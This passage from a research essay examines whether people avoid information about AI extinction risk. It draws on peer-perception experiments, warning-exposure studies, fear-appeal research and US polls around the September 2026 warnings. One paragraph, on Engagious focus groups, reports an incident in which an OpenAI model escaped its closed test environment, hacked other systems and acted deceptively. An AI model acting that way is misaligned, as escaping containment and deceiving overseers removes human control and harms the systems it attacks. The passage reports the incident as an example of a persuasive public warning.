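| Most are doubtful | −0.85 | 0.46 |

Only students who thought most of their peers were doubtful were clearly less willing to talk than those who thought most were concerned. They were also the most mistaken, since just 9 percent of students in the initial screening were doubters or nonbelievers. Students who placed most of their peers in the middle were nearly right, because 53 percent had described themselves as cautious or disengaged.

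Beliefs about other students had a modest effect, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in willingness to talk. Even students who thought most others were concerned leaned slightly against raising the subject. Those who thought others were doubtful expected to seem less competent, but not less likeable. That worry accounted for only about a seventh of the gap in willingness between them and the students who thought others were concerned. Students' beliefs about the American public as a whole made no detectable difference.

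In a second study, Geiger and Swim changed students' beliefs instead of just measuring them. They asked 194 students in classrooms for their opinions on climate change by electronic clicker, then displayed a graph that supposedly showed the room's answers. They had prepared two graphs, one showing that most people in the room were concerned and the other that most were not, and assigned them at random. The students expected to discuss climate change in small groups a few minutes later. They were more willing to do so when the graph matched their own opinion. The experimenter also said that concern was either rising or falling, but this made no difference.

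This second study included students who doubted climate change, and they hesitated about as much as the concerned students did when the room was full of people who disagreed with them. Doubters presumably do not fear climate change, so people can avoid a subject without finding it frightening.

However, every student saw one of the two graphs, so the experiment cannot show whether agreement encouraged people or disagreement put them off. The students also rated their willingness to join a discussion that somebody else had arranged. Bringing up climate change unprompted among friends who are talking about football probably takes more courage.

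### Dread, embarrassment and tact

In *Climate Change in the American Mind*, Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,068 American adults for Yale and George Mason universities in April 2026. Sixty-six percent were at least somewhat worried about global warming, but 69 percent rarely or never discussed it with family and friends. Therefore, at least 35 percent were both worried and mostly silent. Only 17 percent heard people they knew talk about it at least once a month.

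Some of this silence may just reflect a lack of occasions to talk. The share of Americans who heard people they knew discuss global warming at least monthly had fallen by about a third from a peak of 25 percent a few years earlier. The share who heard about it in the media at least monthly had fallen by a similar proportion, from 57 to 39 percent, as one would expect if people talk about what has been in the news.

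Among worried people who have occasion to talk, correcting their beliefs about how much others worry should help show whether embarrassment or dread keeps them quiet. If a woman keeps quiet because she thinks she is the only one who worries, she should talk more once she learns that her friends worry too. If the subject frightens her, the news should have little effect, and it might even frighten her more, since other people's worry is some evidence that the danger is real. Geiger and Swim's second study therefore supports the embarrassment explanation, at least among students discussing climate change.

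The test is imperfect because learning that others are concerned can also make a danger easier to face. People may think that something will now be done about it, much as Bénabou's model suggests. If they then talk about it more, dread could still have been the reason for their earlier silence.

Someone who is only embarrassed to talk about climate change can still read about it in private, while we would expect someone who dreads the subject to avoid both. In Leiserowitz and colleagues' survey, 74 percent said they were at least a little interested in news about the effects of global warming around the world, but only 31 percent discussed the issue at least occasionally. Claiming a little interest is easy, but the difference suggests that many people who don't talk about global warming would still be willing to read about it.

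British evidence also counts against dread as the main cause of silence. In the British Sociological Association's *(Why) do people self-silence?*, Katy Wright and Sarah Irwin report that most of the very concerned people in their survey talked about climate change quite or very often, while most of those who were fairly concerned did so only every now and again. If dread were the main cause, the most concerned people should have talked least.

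Wright and Irwin think both Norgaard and the researchers who study pluralistic ignorance overlook people's relationships. One woman they interviewed had a friend who found climate change boring, and decided she would "rather keep her as a friend and shut up about these things". She had not misjudged her friend's opinion, so there was no misperception to correct. Another participant stopped discussing the climate in front of her son because "he doesn't need doom and gloom". Here dread does cause silence, but the dread is her son's, and she keeps quiet out of kindness. Telling her that he was already worried would give her more reason to change the subject.

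In American focus groups on global warming in 1999, the researcher John Immerwahr found that people kept changing the subject to more familiar topics, such as moral decline, where they felt surer of themselves. He thought they were frustrated because they could see no solution. That frustration could have led them to avoid a painful subject, but their preference for familiar topics suggests they may also have worried about seeming ignorant, as Geiger and Swim's students did.

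### Raising the subject of AI

Concern about AI is common enough that people could similarly underestimate it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A worried person who thinks hardly anyone else is worried is therefore wrong. To find out how many people make this mistake, a survey would need to ask respondents what they believe, what they think their friends and colleagues believe, and how often they talk about the subject.

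Publishing the 73 percent figure might not get people talking, since beliefs about the national public made no difference to Geiger and Swim's students. The figure also covers a wide range of opinion. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" about future AI may still be taken aback by a friend who expects it to kill everyone within ten years. That friend may be right to think that few of her friends agree with her, and if so, telling her what they believe would not make her more willing to speak.

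First-hand accounts of raising AI extinction risk are anecdotes, and many come from people who want others to raise it more. PauseAI says that ridicule is a usual first response and makes others less willing to mention the subject, and that people laughed on camera at the White House the first time it came up there. It also says that politicians fear looking crazy or getting a technical point wrong, and that concerned people worry about being called cultists or conspiracy theorists. The AI researcher Jeff Clune recalled that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried".

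Nearly all of these reasons concern reputation. PauseAI uses the fear of death mainly to explain why people find the danger hard to believe or act on, not why they find it hard to mention. This emphasis on reputation fits Geiger and Swim's results better than it fits an explanation based on dread. But PauseAI does not say how often people laugh, and those who do may be nervous or sincerely find the idea silly. Clune was also describing a risk to his career that most people do not face. A hairdresser who mentions AI extinction to a client risks an awkward few minutes, and the gym trainers in Oliver's anecdote raised it with a customer without apparent embarrassment.

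The fear of seeming ignorant may be stronger with AI than with climate change. Someone who says she is worried about AI may have to explain how software could kill people, which few people could do with confidence. Knowing that her friends are worried too would not help her explain it, though friends who share her worry might be less likely to ask her to.

If people keep quiet about AI because they are embarrassed, their silence is not information avoidance. A woman who changes the subject whenever AI comes up at work may go home and read about it for an hour. She would tell a pollster that she never discusses AI, even though a newspaper's records would show her among the most frequent readers of its AI coverage.

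## Experiments that show people warnings about AI

Most experiments on AI extinction warnings are forced-exposure experiments, in which researchers assign people a message to read or watch and do not let them skip it. This is a good way to learn whether a warning persuades people or makes them defensive, but it cannot show how many people would have avoided the warning at home.

### What warnings do to people who read them

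*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Its three online experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about either existential risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

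The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about the same as if a quarter of readers had moved up one point and the rest hadn't moved. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points. That increase was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

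Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Regardless of what they read, people thought AI was more likely to cause the present harms than a catastrophe. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings might still distract governments and funders, which a survey of individuals cannot test.

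On average, people who read extinction warnings became slightly more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The opposite would be expected if the warnings made most people defensive, though an average could hide a minority who did react that way. Hoes and Gilardi also measured feelings towards AI and whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those results would be more informative about dread and action, but the article does not report them.

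Longer texts also change some opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society much more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. It is unclear whether the packet changed their views on humans losing control of AI, the topic closest to extinction. The study asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

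The researchers also tested participants' comprehension and dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine questions right. Only 3 of the 100 Doomsday readers failed, compared with 16 percent of those who read neutral articles about chatbots and similar systems. The tests covered different articles, so the Doomsday questions may have been easier. Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that much of the population may be incapable of engaging with extinction warnings, but nearly all of these readers could follow alarming material when they were paid to read it.

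In a smaller pilot study, Wilson, an advocate of a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 people read one of four short explanations of catastrophic risk. After about three minutes of reading, 79 percent said they were more concerned. This figure is probably too high. The study had no control group, 20 of the 100 were friends and family, and Wilson asked people directly how the text had affected them, which encourages polite answers.

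### When a warning becomes believable

The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

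For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

Their reaction suggests that disbelief and ignorance had held them back more than dread had. Horror did not make them reject the message and seems to have made it more persuasive. But the participants had agreed to sit through the script, and Engagious gives no sample size. Engagious also made other changes to the script, such as acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. In the first round, participants had supported all six policies described to them whether or not they worried about catastrophe,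 so people may not need to think about extinction to back regulation.

Message tests measure whether a claim persuades people, and a false claim may also persuade them. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises the polling firm Blue Rose Research for testing a political advertisement that said AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. ITIF says the figure has no credible basis. Someone who turns away from such an advertisement may be sensibly avoiding a bad argument.

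### Audiences that chose to come

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at their own event, a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

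The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or leave humanity permanently powerless, rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which Kestin and Soares represent by their midpoints. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times.

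People who had heard less about the subject moved more:

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers did not recoil from the argument, though there were only 15 of them and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. They may have raised their estimates more simply because the arguments were new to them. They did not have more room to rise, since the groups had started with similar estimates.

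But all of these people had chosen to attend an evening talk about human extinction. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In an earlier survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the same statement and 26 percent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more. This reason was mentioned by 36 percent of those who disagreed, or about 9 percent of everyone surveyed. It suggests low issue salience, though someone who found the subject too distressing to think about might well give the same reason.

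In the Harvard surveys, 40 of the 129 people who answered the first survey did not complete the second. Some may have left because they found the talk too upsetting, but another 24 people answered only the second survey, so many of the missing responses probably came from lateness or forgetting.

### Views and viewing time

Online videos are closer to ordinary life because viewers choose what to start and when to stop. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One video it paid another YouTube creator to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

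The famous presenter's audience was two hundred times larger, which is easier to explain by who came across the videos than by dread. Popular channels have subscribers, and YouTube recommends them widely. If dread were the main obstacle, a famous presenter should not have made such a large difference. But some viewers may have clicked because they liked the presenter, without knowing how grim the subject would be.

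Most people who start a video do not finish it. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch assumed, based on conversations with creators, that viewers watch about 33 percent of a typical AI safety video. One creator replied that viewers watched an average of 12 percent of podcasts but about 40 percent of a good 12-minute video. That is nearly five minutes, longer than Wilson's participants spent reading.

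These percentages do not show that people left because they were frightened, since viewers also abandon long videos on subjects such as cooking. When they left would be more informative. It would be some evidence of avoidance if an ordinary video about AI lost an unusual number of viewers in the minute after the presenter mentioned extinction, but lost fewer after an equally abrupt change to a dull subject. Creators could check this easily, because YouTube gives them a graph of how many viewers remain at each point.

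### Whether reminders of death put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues base their claim that people avoid extinction messages on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. According to the theory, people control their terror of death by holding on to their self-esteem and to a worldview that gives life meaning, such as a religion or a nation.

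Later versions of the theory describe two kinds of defence. While people are consciously thinking about death, they push the thought away or tell themselves that death is a long way off. Once the thought has faded, they defend their worldview, for example by judging critics of their country more harshly.

The claim about AI depends on people pushing away the thought of extinction, but much of the best-known evidence on reactions to death is about people defending their worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 1989 paper for their statement that people avoid or reject information about mortality. In the paper's most famous experiment, American judges who had just written about their own death set an average bail of $455 for a woman accused of prostitution, compared with $50 among judges who had not. This result is striking if true, but the judges were punishing someone and had no chance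 to avoid information.

The worldview effect has also proved hard to reproduce. Many Labs 4, a replication project published in 2022, repeated a 1994 experiment in which American students wrote about either their own death or watching television. They then rated the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. The theory predicts that thinking about death will make students favour the pro-American writer more strongly. Across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, writing about death did not have this effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised the laboratory.

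Defenders of the theory objected that the project had departed from its own plan by including laboratories with too few participants. When they left those out, the effect appeared in the laboratories that had received expert advice. Another team then analysed the data in many ways, and most of the analyses favoured no effect. An older meta-analysis of 277 experiments had found a fairly large effect, but journals' preference for positive results could have inflated it.

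The failed replication weakens the theory but doesn't settle whether people avoid thinking about death. They might avoid it simply because it is unpleasant, even if thinking about death has no effect on their patriotism. A successful replication would not have shown that people skip articles about AI, either.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own results are a better test, because other messages in their survey also concerned death. Respondents ranked messages about weapons of mass destruction above those about existential risk, although such weapons kill on a huge scale. They ranked messages about children near the top, and in focus groups people repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Web searches about AI and suicide rose sharply when those stories appeared in the news. So people do not avoid every story in which AI leads to someone's death.

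*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is another awkward case for the avoidance explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues say it succeeded in mobilising the public, and explain in a footnote that viewers could relate to it because they knew of Hiroshima or remembered the Second World War. This is reasonable, but it implies that people will watch and respond to a film about mass death if they can picture it.

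Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction warnings provoke deep anxiety about death, but also that the warnings are too abstract for people to relate to. These objections are in tension, though each could be true of different people. A ranking of messages cannot show how many people react in each way.

### High threat and low efficacy

Research on fear appeals, messages meant to change behaviour by frightening people, gives a more precise reason to expect avoidance. In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model in which people who receive such a message first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they judge it trivial, they stop paying attention. If they judge it serious, they consider efficacy, which is whether anything would work against the threat and whether they could do it themselves.

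People who think the threat is serious and efficacy is high try to control the danger. A smoker frightened of cancer, for example, might sign up for a course that she expects to help her quit. Those who think the threat is serious but efficacy is low try to control their fear instead. They may deny the threat, get angry at whoever is warning them or avoid thinking about it. Witte called this last response defensive avoidance.

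An AI extinction warning describes an extreme threat that an ordinary reader can do very little about. Witte's model therefore predicts defensive avoidance among readers who take the danger seriously. Readers who find the idea absurd dismiss the warning at the model's first step and never become afraid. Both groups ignore the subject, so the model allows for avoidance as well as indifference.

The evidence that fear backfires is weak. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis of fear appeals covering 127 papers and 27,372 people. On average, the appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which would put the average recipient ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. Appeals that told people what they could do had about twice the effect of those that did not, but even those without such advice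 worked on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

An earlier and much smaller meta-analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues was more favourable to Witte. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

Neither result transfers easily to AI. Most fear appeals concern health, and even those that give no advice usually describe a threat with an obvious remedy, such as not smoking. A message about a threat with no remedy may work less well than any message in these studies.

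A message can succeed in every forced-exposure experiment and still fail in public because too few people choose to read it. Suppose 40 percent of people choose to read a mild warning and it persuades 10 percent of those readers, or 4 in every 100 people overall. A more frightening version persuades 15 percent of its readers, but only 20 percent of people choose to read it, so it persuades 3 in every 100. In an experiment that made everyone read both, the frightening version would look more effective. Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that fear appeals do not backfire is therefore compatible with many people avoiding them.

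Political scientists have met the same problem with partisan television. Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson ran experiments in which some participants had to watch a political programme while others could switch to entertainment. The political programmes had weaker effects when participants had a choice, because many chose entertainment instead.

### An experiment that would let people refuse

A direct test would offer people a warning and let them turn it down. Researchers could recruit adults for a general survey without mentioning AI, since people who avoid the subject might not sign up for a study about it. Among questions on other topics, the researchers would ask participants whether they had heard that AI might cause extinction, how likely they thought it was, and how they expected to feel while reading about it. The awareness question is essential because only about a third of Americans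 are aware of the risk, according to *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

A week later, each person would see a headline and choose between reading the article and looking at a blank screen. Both would take four minutes, so nobody would save time by refusing to read. The headline would be for either an extinction warning or a neutral article about AI, such as one on how engineers cool data centres, chosen at random.

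Offering payment would show how strongly people want to avoid reading an article, as it did with the herpes tests. Participants would go down a list, saying whether they would read the article for 25 cents, for 50 cents and so on up to $5. The computer would then pick one line at random and carry out the participant's choice, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. If people typically wanted 50 cents to read about cooling and $2 to read the warning, the extra $1.50 would measure how much they wanted to avoid what was different about the warning. The researchers would also need a comprehension test like Hou and colleagues' to check that people who took the money read the article.

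Part of that $1.50 might be compensation for irritation, since someone who thinks the warnings are nonsense may want to be paid to read one. Adding a third headline that is annoying but not frightening, perhaps for an article claiming that aliens built the pyramids, could show how much people want to be paid for irritation alone. Dread would be the better explanation if people demanded much more money to read the warning than the pyramid article, and if those who demanded the most thought extinction plausible and expected to feel worst.

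To test Witte's model, the researchers would offer half of the participants something useful to do about AI risk, such as a letter ready to send to their representative. They should offer it before participants choose whether to read the article, and let them keep it either way. If the letter came only with the article, indifferent people would also have a new reason to read. A separate offer should mainly lower the price that frightened people ask for reading. Finding a suitable action would be hard, because the researchers should not promise more than they can support.

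The experiment would need to be large. If 5 percent of people refuse to read the neutral item at any price on the list and 10 percent refuse the warning, about 430 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the letter halves that difference would take about 3,200 people in each of four groups, or nearly 13,000 in total, somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments.

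Refusing to read a warning once, in a survey, may not reflect how someone usually behaves. Researchers could ask participants to share a month of their browsing history and check whether those who wanted the most money to read the warning also opened the fewest articles about AI.

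## Polls on AI before and after the warnings of September 2026

Opinion polls can show where people drop out between hearing about AI and acting on it, though not why someone skipped an article. People are unlikely to write to a politician about extinction unless they have heard of AI, connect it with the end of humanity, worry about it, and care about it more than most other problems. Those who avoid the subject out of fear should worry and then stop paying attention, while those who are ignorant or sceptical should drop out before they worry.

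### How much people hear about AI

Americans hear much more about AI than they did in 2022. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, 48 percent said they had heard or read a lot about it. The figure was 26 percent in 2022, 33 percent in 2023, 40 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. Pew dropped a short introduction from the question in 2026, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable. About 4 percent had heard nothing or did not answer in 2026, down from 15 percent in 2022.

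People can hear a lot about AI without hearing that it might kill everyone. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind, 29 percent mentioned chatbots. Only 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction, such as *The Terminator*, and 4 percent gave a negative view of AI.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful for studying avoidance because it also shows who hears least. It surveyed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, nearly all of whom had also taken part in February and March. In the summer, 24 percent had heard only a little or nothing about AI, about the same as the 22 percent in the spring. The share varied widely between groups, as did the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years:

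| Group | Heard little or nothing about AI | Expected a negative effect on the US |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 11% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 31% | 30% |
| Had not used AI in the past month | 47% | 54% |
| Had used AI many times or almost every day | 9% | 29% |

If fear kept people from hearing about AI, the gloomier groups should have heard less. People who don't use AI were gloomier and had heard less, but young adults were much gloomier than older people and had heard much more. A simpler explanation for the non-users is that people who dislike AI may choose not to use it, and so have fewer occasions to hear about it.

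Annenberg asked about AI's effect on the country, not about extinction. Many of the pessimists may have been thinking of jobs or privacy, since 58 percent expected a negative effect on jobs and 69 percent expected one on privacy.

### Thinking of AI as a cause of extinction

A poll that asks whether AI might destroy humanity suggests the idea to respondents. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers, measures how many people already have the idea by asking them to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts a person as aware if the list includes AI, robots or computers.

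By this measure, awareness among Americans rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in a fourth survey. That last survey had 300 participants and a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the rise from 7 percent is much too large to be chance. But the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and they may know more about AI than the average American. The Observatory calls the method rough and says some participants clearly did not take the questions seriously.

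The method also counts some people who know of the danger as unaware of it. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 Americans choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. Someone who chose those three could not also choose AI, but might have read a lot about it and think it less likely to cause extinction. The rise since 2022 could therefore reflect people moving AI up their lists as well as people hearing of the danger for the first time.

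Even so, most Americans did not think of AI unprompted. People can only avoid information they know exists, and many of these Americans may not know about the warnings. Others may have heard once that AI could cause human extinction and forgotten it.

### Worry about the end of the human race

Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable data on how American attitudes to AI have changed is rare. Pollsters seldom repeat questions about AI, but the polling firm YouGov has asked since 2023 how concerned people are that AI might end the human race.

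| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern that AI would end humanity fell by about ten points after 2023 and then recovered. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), the last of these surveys, 18 percent were very concerned, the same share as in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you* (2023). Over the same period, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by about half. On balance, hearing more about AI did not make people more or less afraid of this outcome.

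According to SmarterArticles, the share of Americans who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by the middle of 2026. In August 2026, McClain and Park reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young adults' concern was still rising and that they worried about losing jobs. Growing concern about AI in general does not necessarily mean that people are thinking more about extinction.

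A comment on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that YouGov's question is ambiguous. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million could reasonably answer "not very concerned", because it is so unlikely, or "very concerned", because it would be so terrible. The ambiguity matters less for the trend, since it was present in every poll.

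Small changes in wording matter too. Early in 2026, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 percent were. AI is a technology, so this figure should have been at least as high as the 45 percent who were concerned about AI. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but either way it shows that gaps of a few points between polls mean little.

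Worry about extinction is more common among people who know more about AI. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned in late 2024, compared with 36 percent overall. In 2023, YouGov found that 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37 percent of those who never did. Nearly the same share of each group (70 and 69 percent) worried that nuclear weapons would end the human race, so the frequent users were not just more anxious in general.

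So people who do not use AI are gloomier about its effect on the country but were less worried about extinction, at least in 2023. This makes it hard to argue that they hear so little about AI because they dread extinction. Reading about AI could also cause the worry. A study would have to follow the same people over time to see whether those who become frightened then read less.

YouGov also asked Americans how they felt about advances in AI, and let them choose as many answers as they liked. In the spring of 2026, 54 percent chose "cautious", 38 percent "skeptical", 31 percent "curious", 23 percent "scared" and only 11 percent "indifferent". People avoid information in this sense only if they find it painful, and the roughly one in four who were scared may well find news about AI painful. Some of them were probably scared for their jobs rather than of extinction, though, and some people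 who would find an article on extinction painful may not have chosen "scared" because they had managed not to think about it.

Extinction also worries people less than other harms do. In the same survey, 63 percent were very concerned about misleading fake videos and recordings, 57 percent about humans losing oversight of decisions and 45 percent about job losses. Of those 15 harms, AI reinforcing society's biases worried people least, but 37 percent were still very concerned about it, about twice the 18 percent who were very concerned about the end of the human race.

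### Where AI ranks among political issues

Few voters treat AI as a priority, even among those who think it will probably kill everyone. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven percent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of all respondents thought extinction likely and did not place AI in their top two.

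These figures imply that about 2 percent of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 in 73). Rounding makes both percentages approximate, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether a voter ranked it as a top issue. Most of the voters who did rank AI highly did not think extinction likely, so they presumably had some other reason.

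The title's "don't care" overstates the poll's findings. A voter who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and healthcare and still care a good deal about AI. She may also choose the issues where she thinks her vote will make a difference.

SmarterArticles makes a similar argument from a March 2026 Gallup survey, in which 61 percent of Americans worried a great deal about healthcare and AI did not appear among the 16 subjects. But Gallup gave respondents the list of subjects to rate, so they could not express worry about AI. The *Argument* poll is much better evidence of low issue salience.

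Avoidance could explain low salience. Someone who keeps the thought of extinction separate from the rest of her life might admit the danger to a pollster and then not think of it when asked about politics. But the poll results would be the same if people had never given extinction much thought and called it "likely" because they were asked for an opinion.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the news about AI extinction risk suddenly got worse, on known dates. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had helped to train AI models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The next day Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with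 our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet for making an AI far more capable than humans safe.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies should pace the growth of AI's abilities. SmarterArticles reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. President Trump did not support him. He had said on 11 September that he had no concerns about extinction, and soon afterwards he called such fears a hoax. Others accepted that there was a problem but doubted the remedy. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts thought the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic.

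This was the closest thing so far to a natural test of the ostrich effect for AI. If the effect were present, attention would fall after 8 September.

The polls are not a clean test of information avoidance, because coverage increased as the news got worse, and even people who were trying to avoid the subject must have heard more about it. Other events had also prepared the public. AI researchers had resigned over safety before, and Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, would have expected this resignation to attract little notice. He thinks the public was more receptive than it had been to earlier warnings, partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because OpenAI had produced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and which mathematicians had struggled with for generations.

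### Polls taken after the warnings

Polls found high levels of concern within days, but each pollster asked a different question. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a poll of 2,064 adults for the news outlet *Politico*, in which 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. That total comprises 17 percent who said this outcome was almost certain, 20 percent who called the risk significant and 26 percent who called it moderate. Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned.

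It is tempting to line these figures up with earlier ones and conclude that fear shot up. SmarterArticles does something like this when it says that belief "rose on cue", having earlier given YouGov's 53 percent for October 2025. The trouble is clear when all of the main polls from that period appear together:

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
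| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| *Politico*, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

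Differences in the questions are much more likely than a change in opinion to explain most of the variation between these polls. If the results were a trend, the share of people expecting extinction would have halved between October and June and more than doubled by September. Calling a risk "moderate" requires less belief in the danger than calling extinction "likely", and being "somewhat concerned" that something "could" threaten survival requires even less. Many of Quinnipiac's respondents also may not have been thinking of AI acting by itself. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing so on their own.

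Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March. Fifty-three percent said that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since then. So three weeks of frightening news did not noticeably change how people thought AI would affect them personally. It may have changed their views on extinction, but Quinnipiac did not report an earlier figure for that.

YouGov's older question allows a comparison with 2023, but only by political outlook. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 61 percent of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023. Among conservatives, the share went from 45 percent to 44 percent. Roughly a quarter of American adults call themselves liberal, so the rise among liberals alone would add about 5 points to the national figure. Some of that rise may have come before the warnings.

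Other polls also found a political divide. In *Politico*'s poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of those who voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, reports that 53 percent of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

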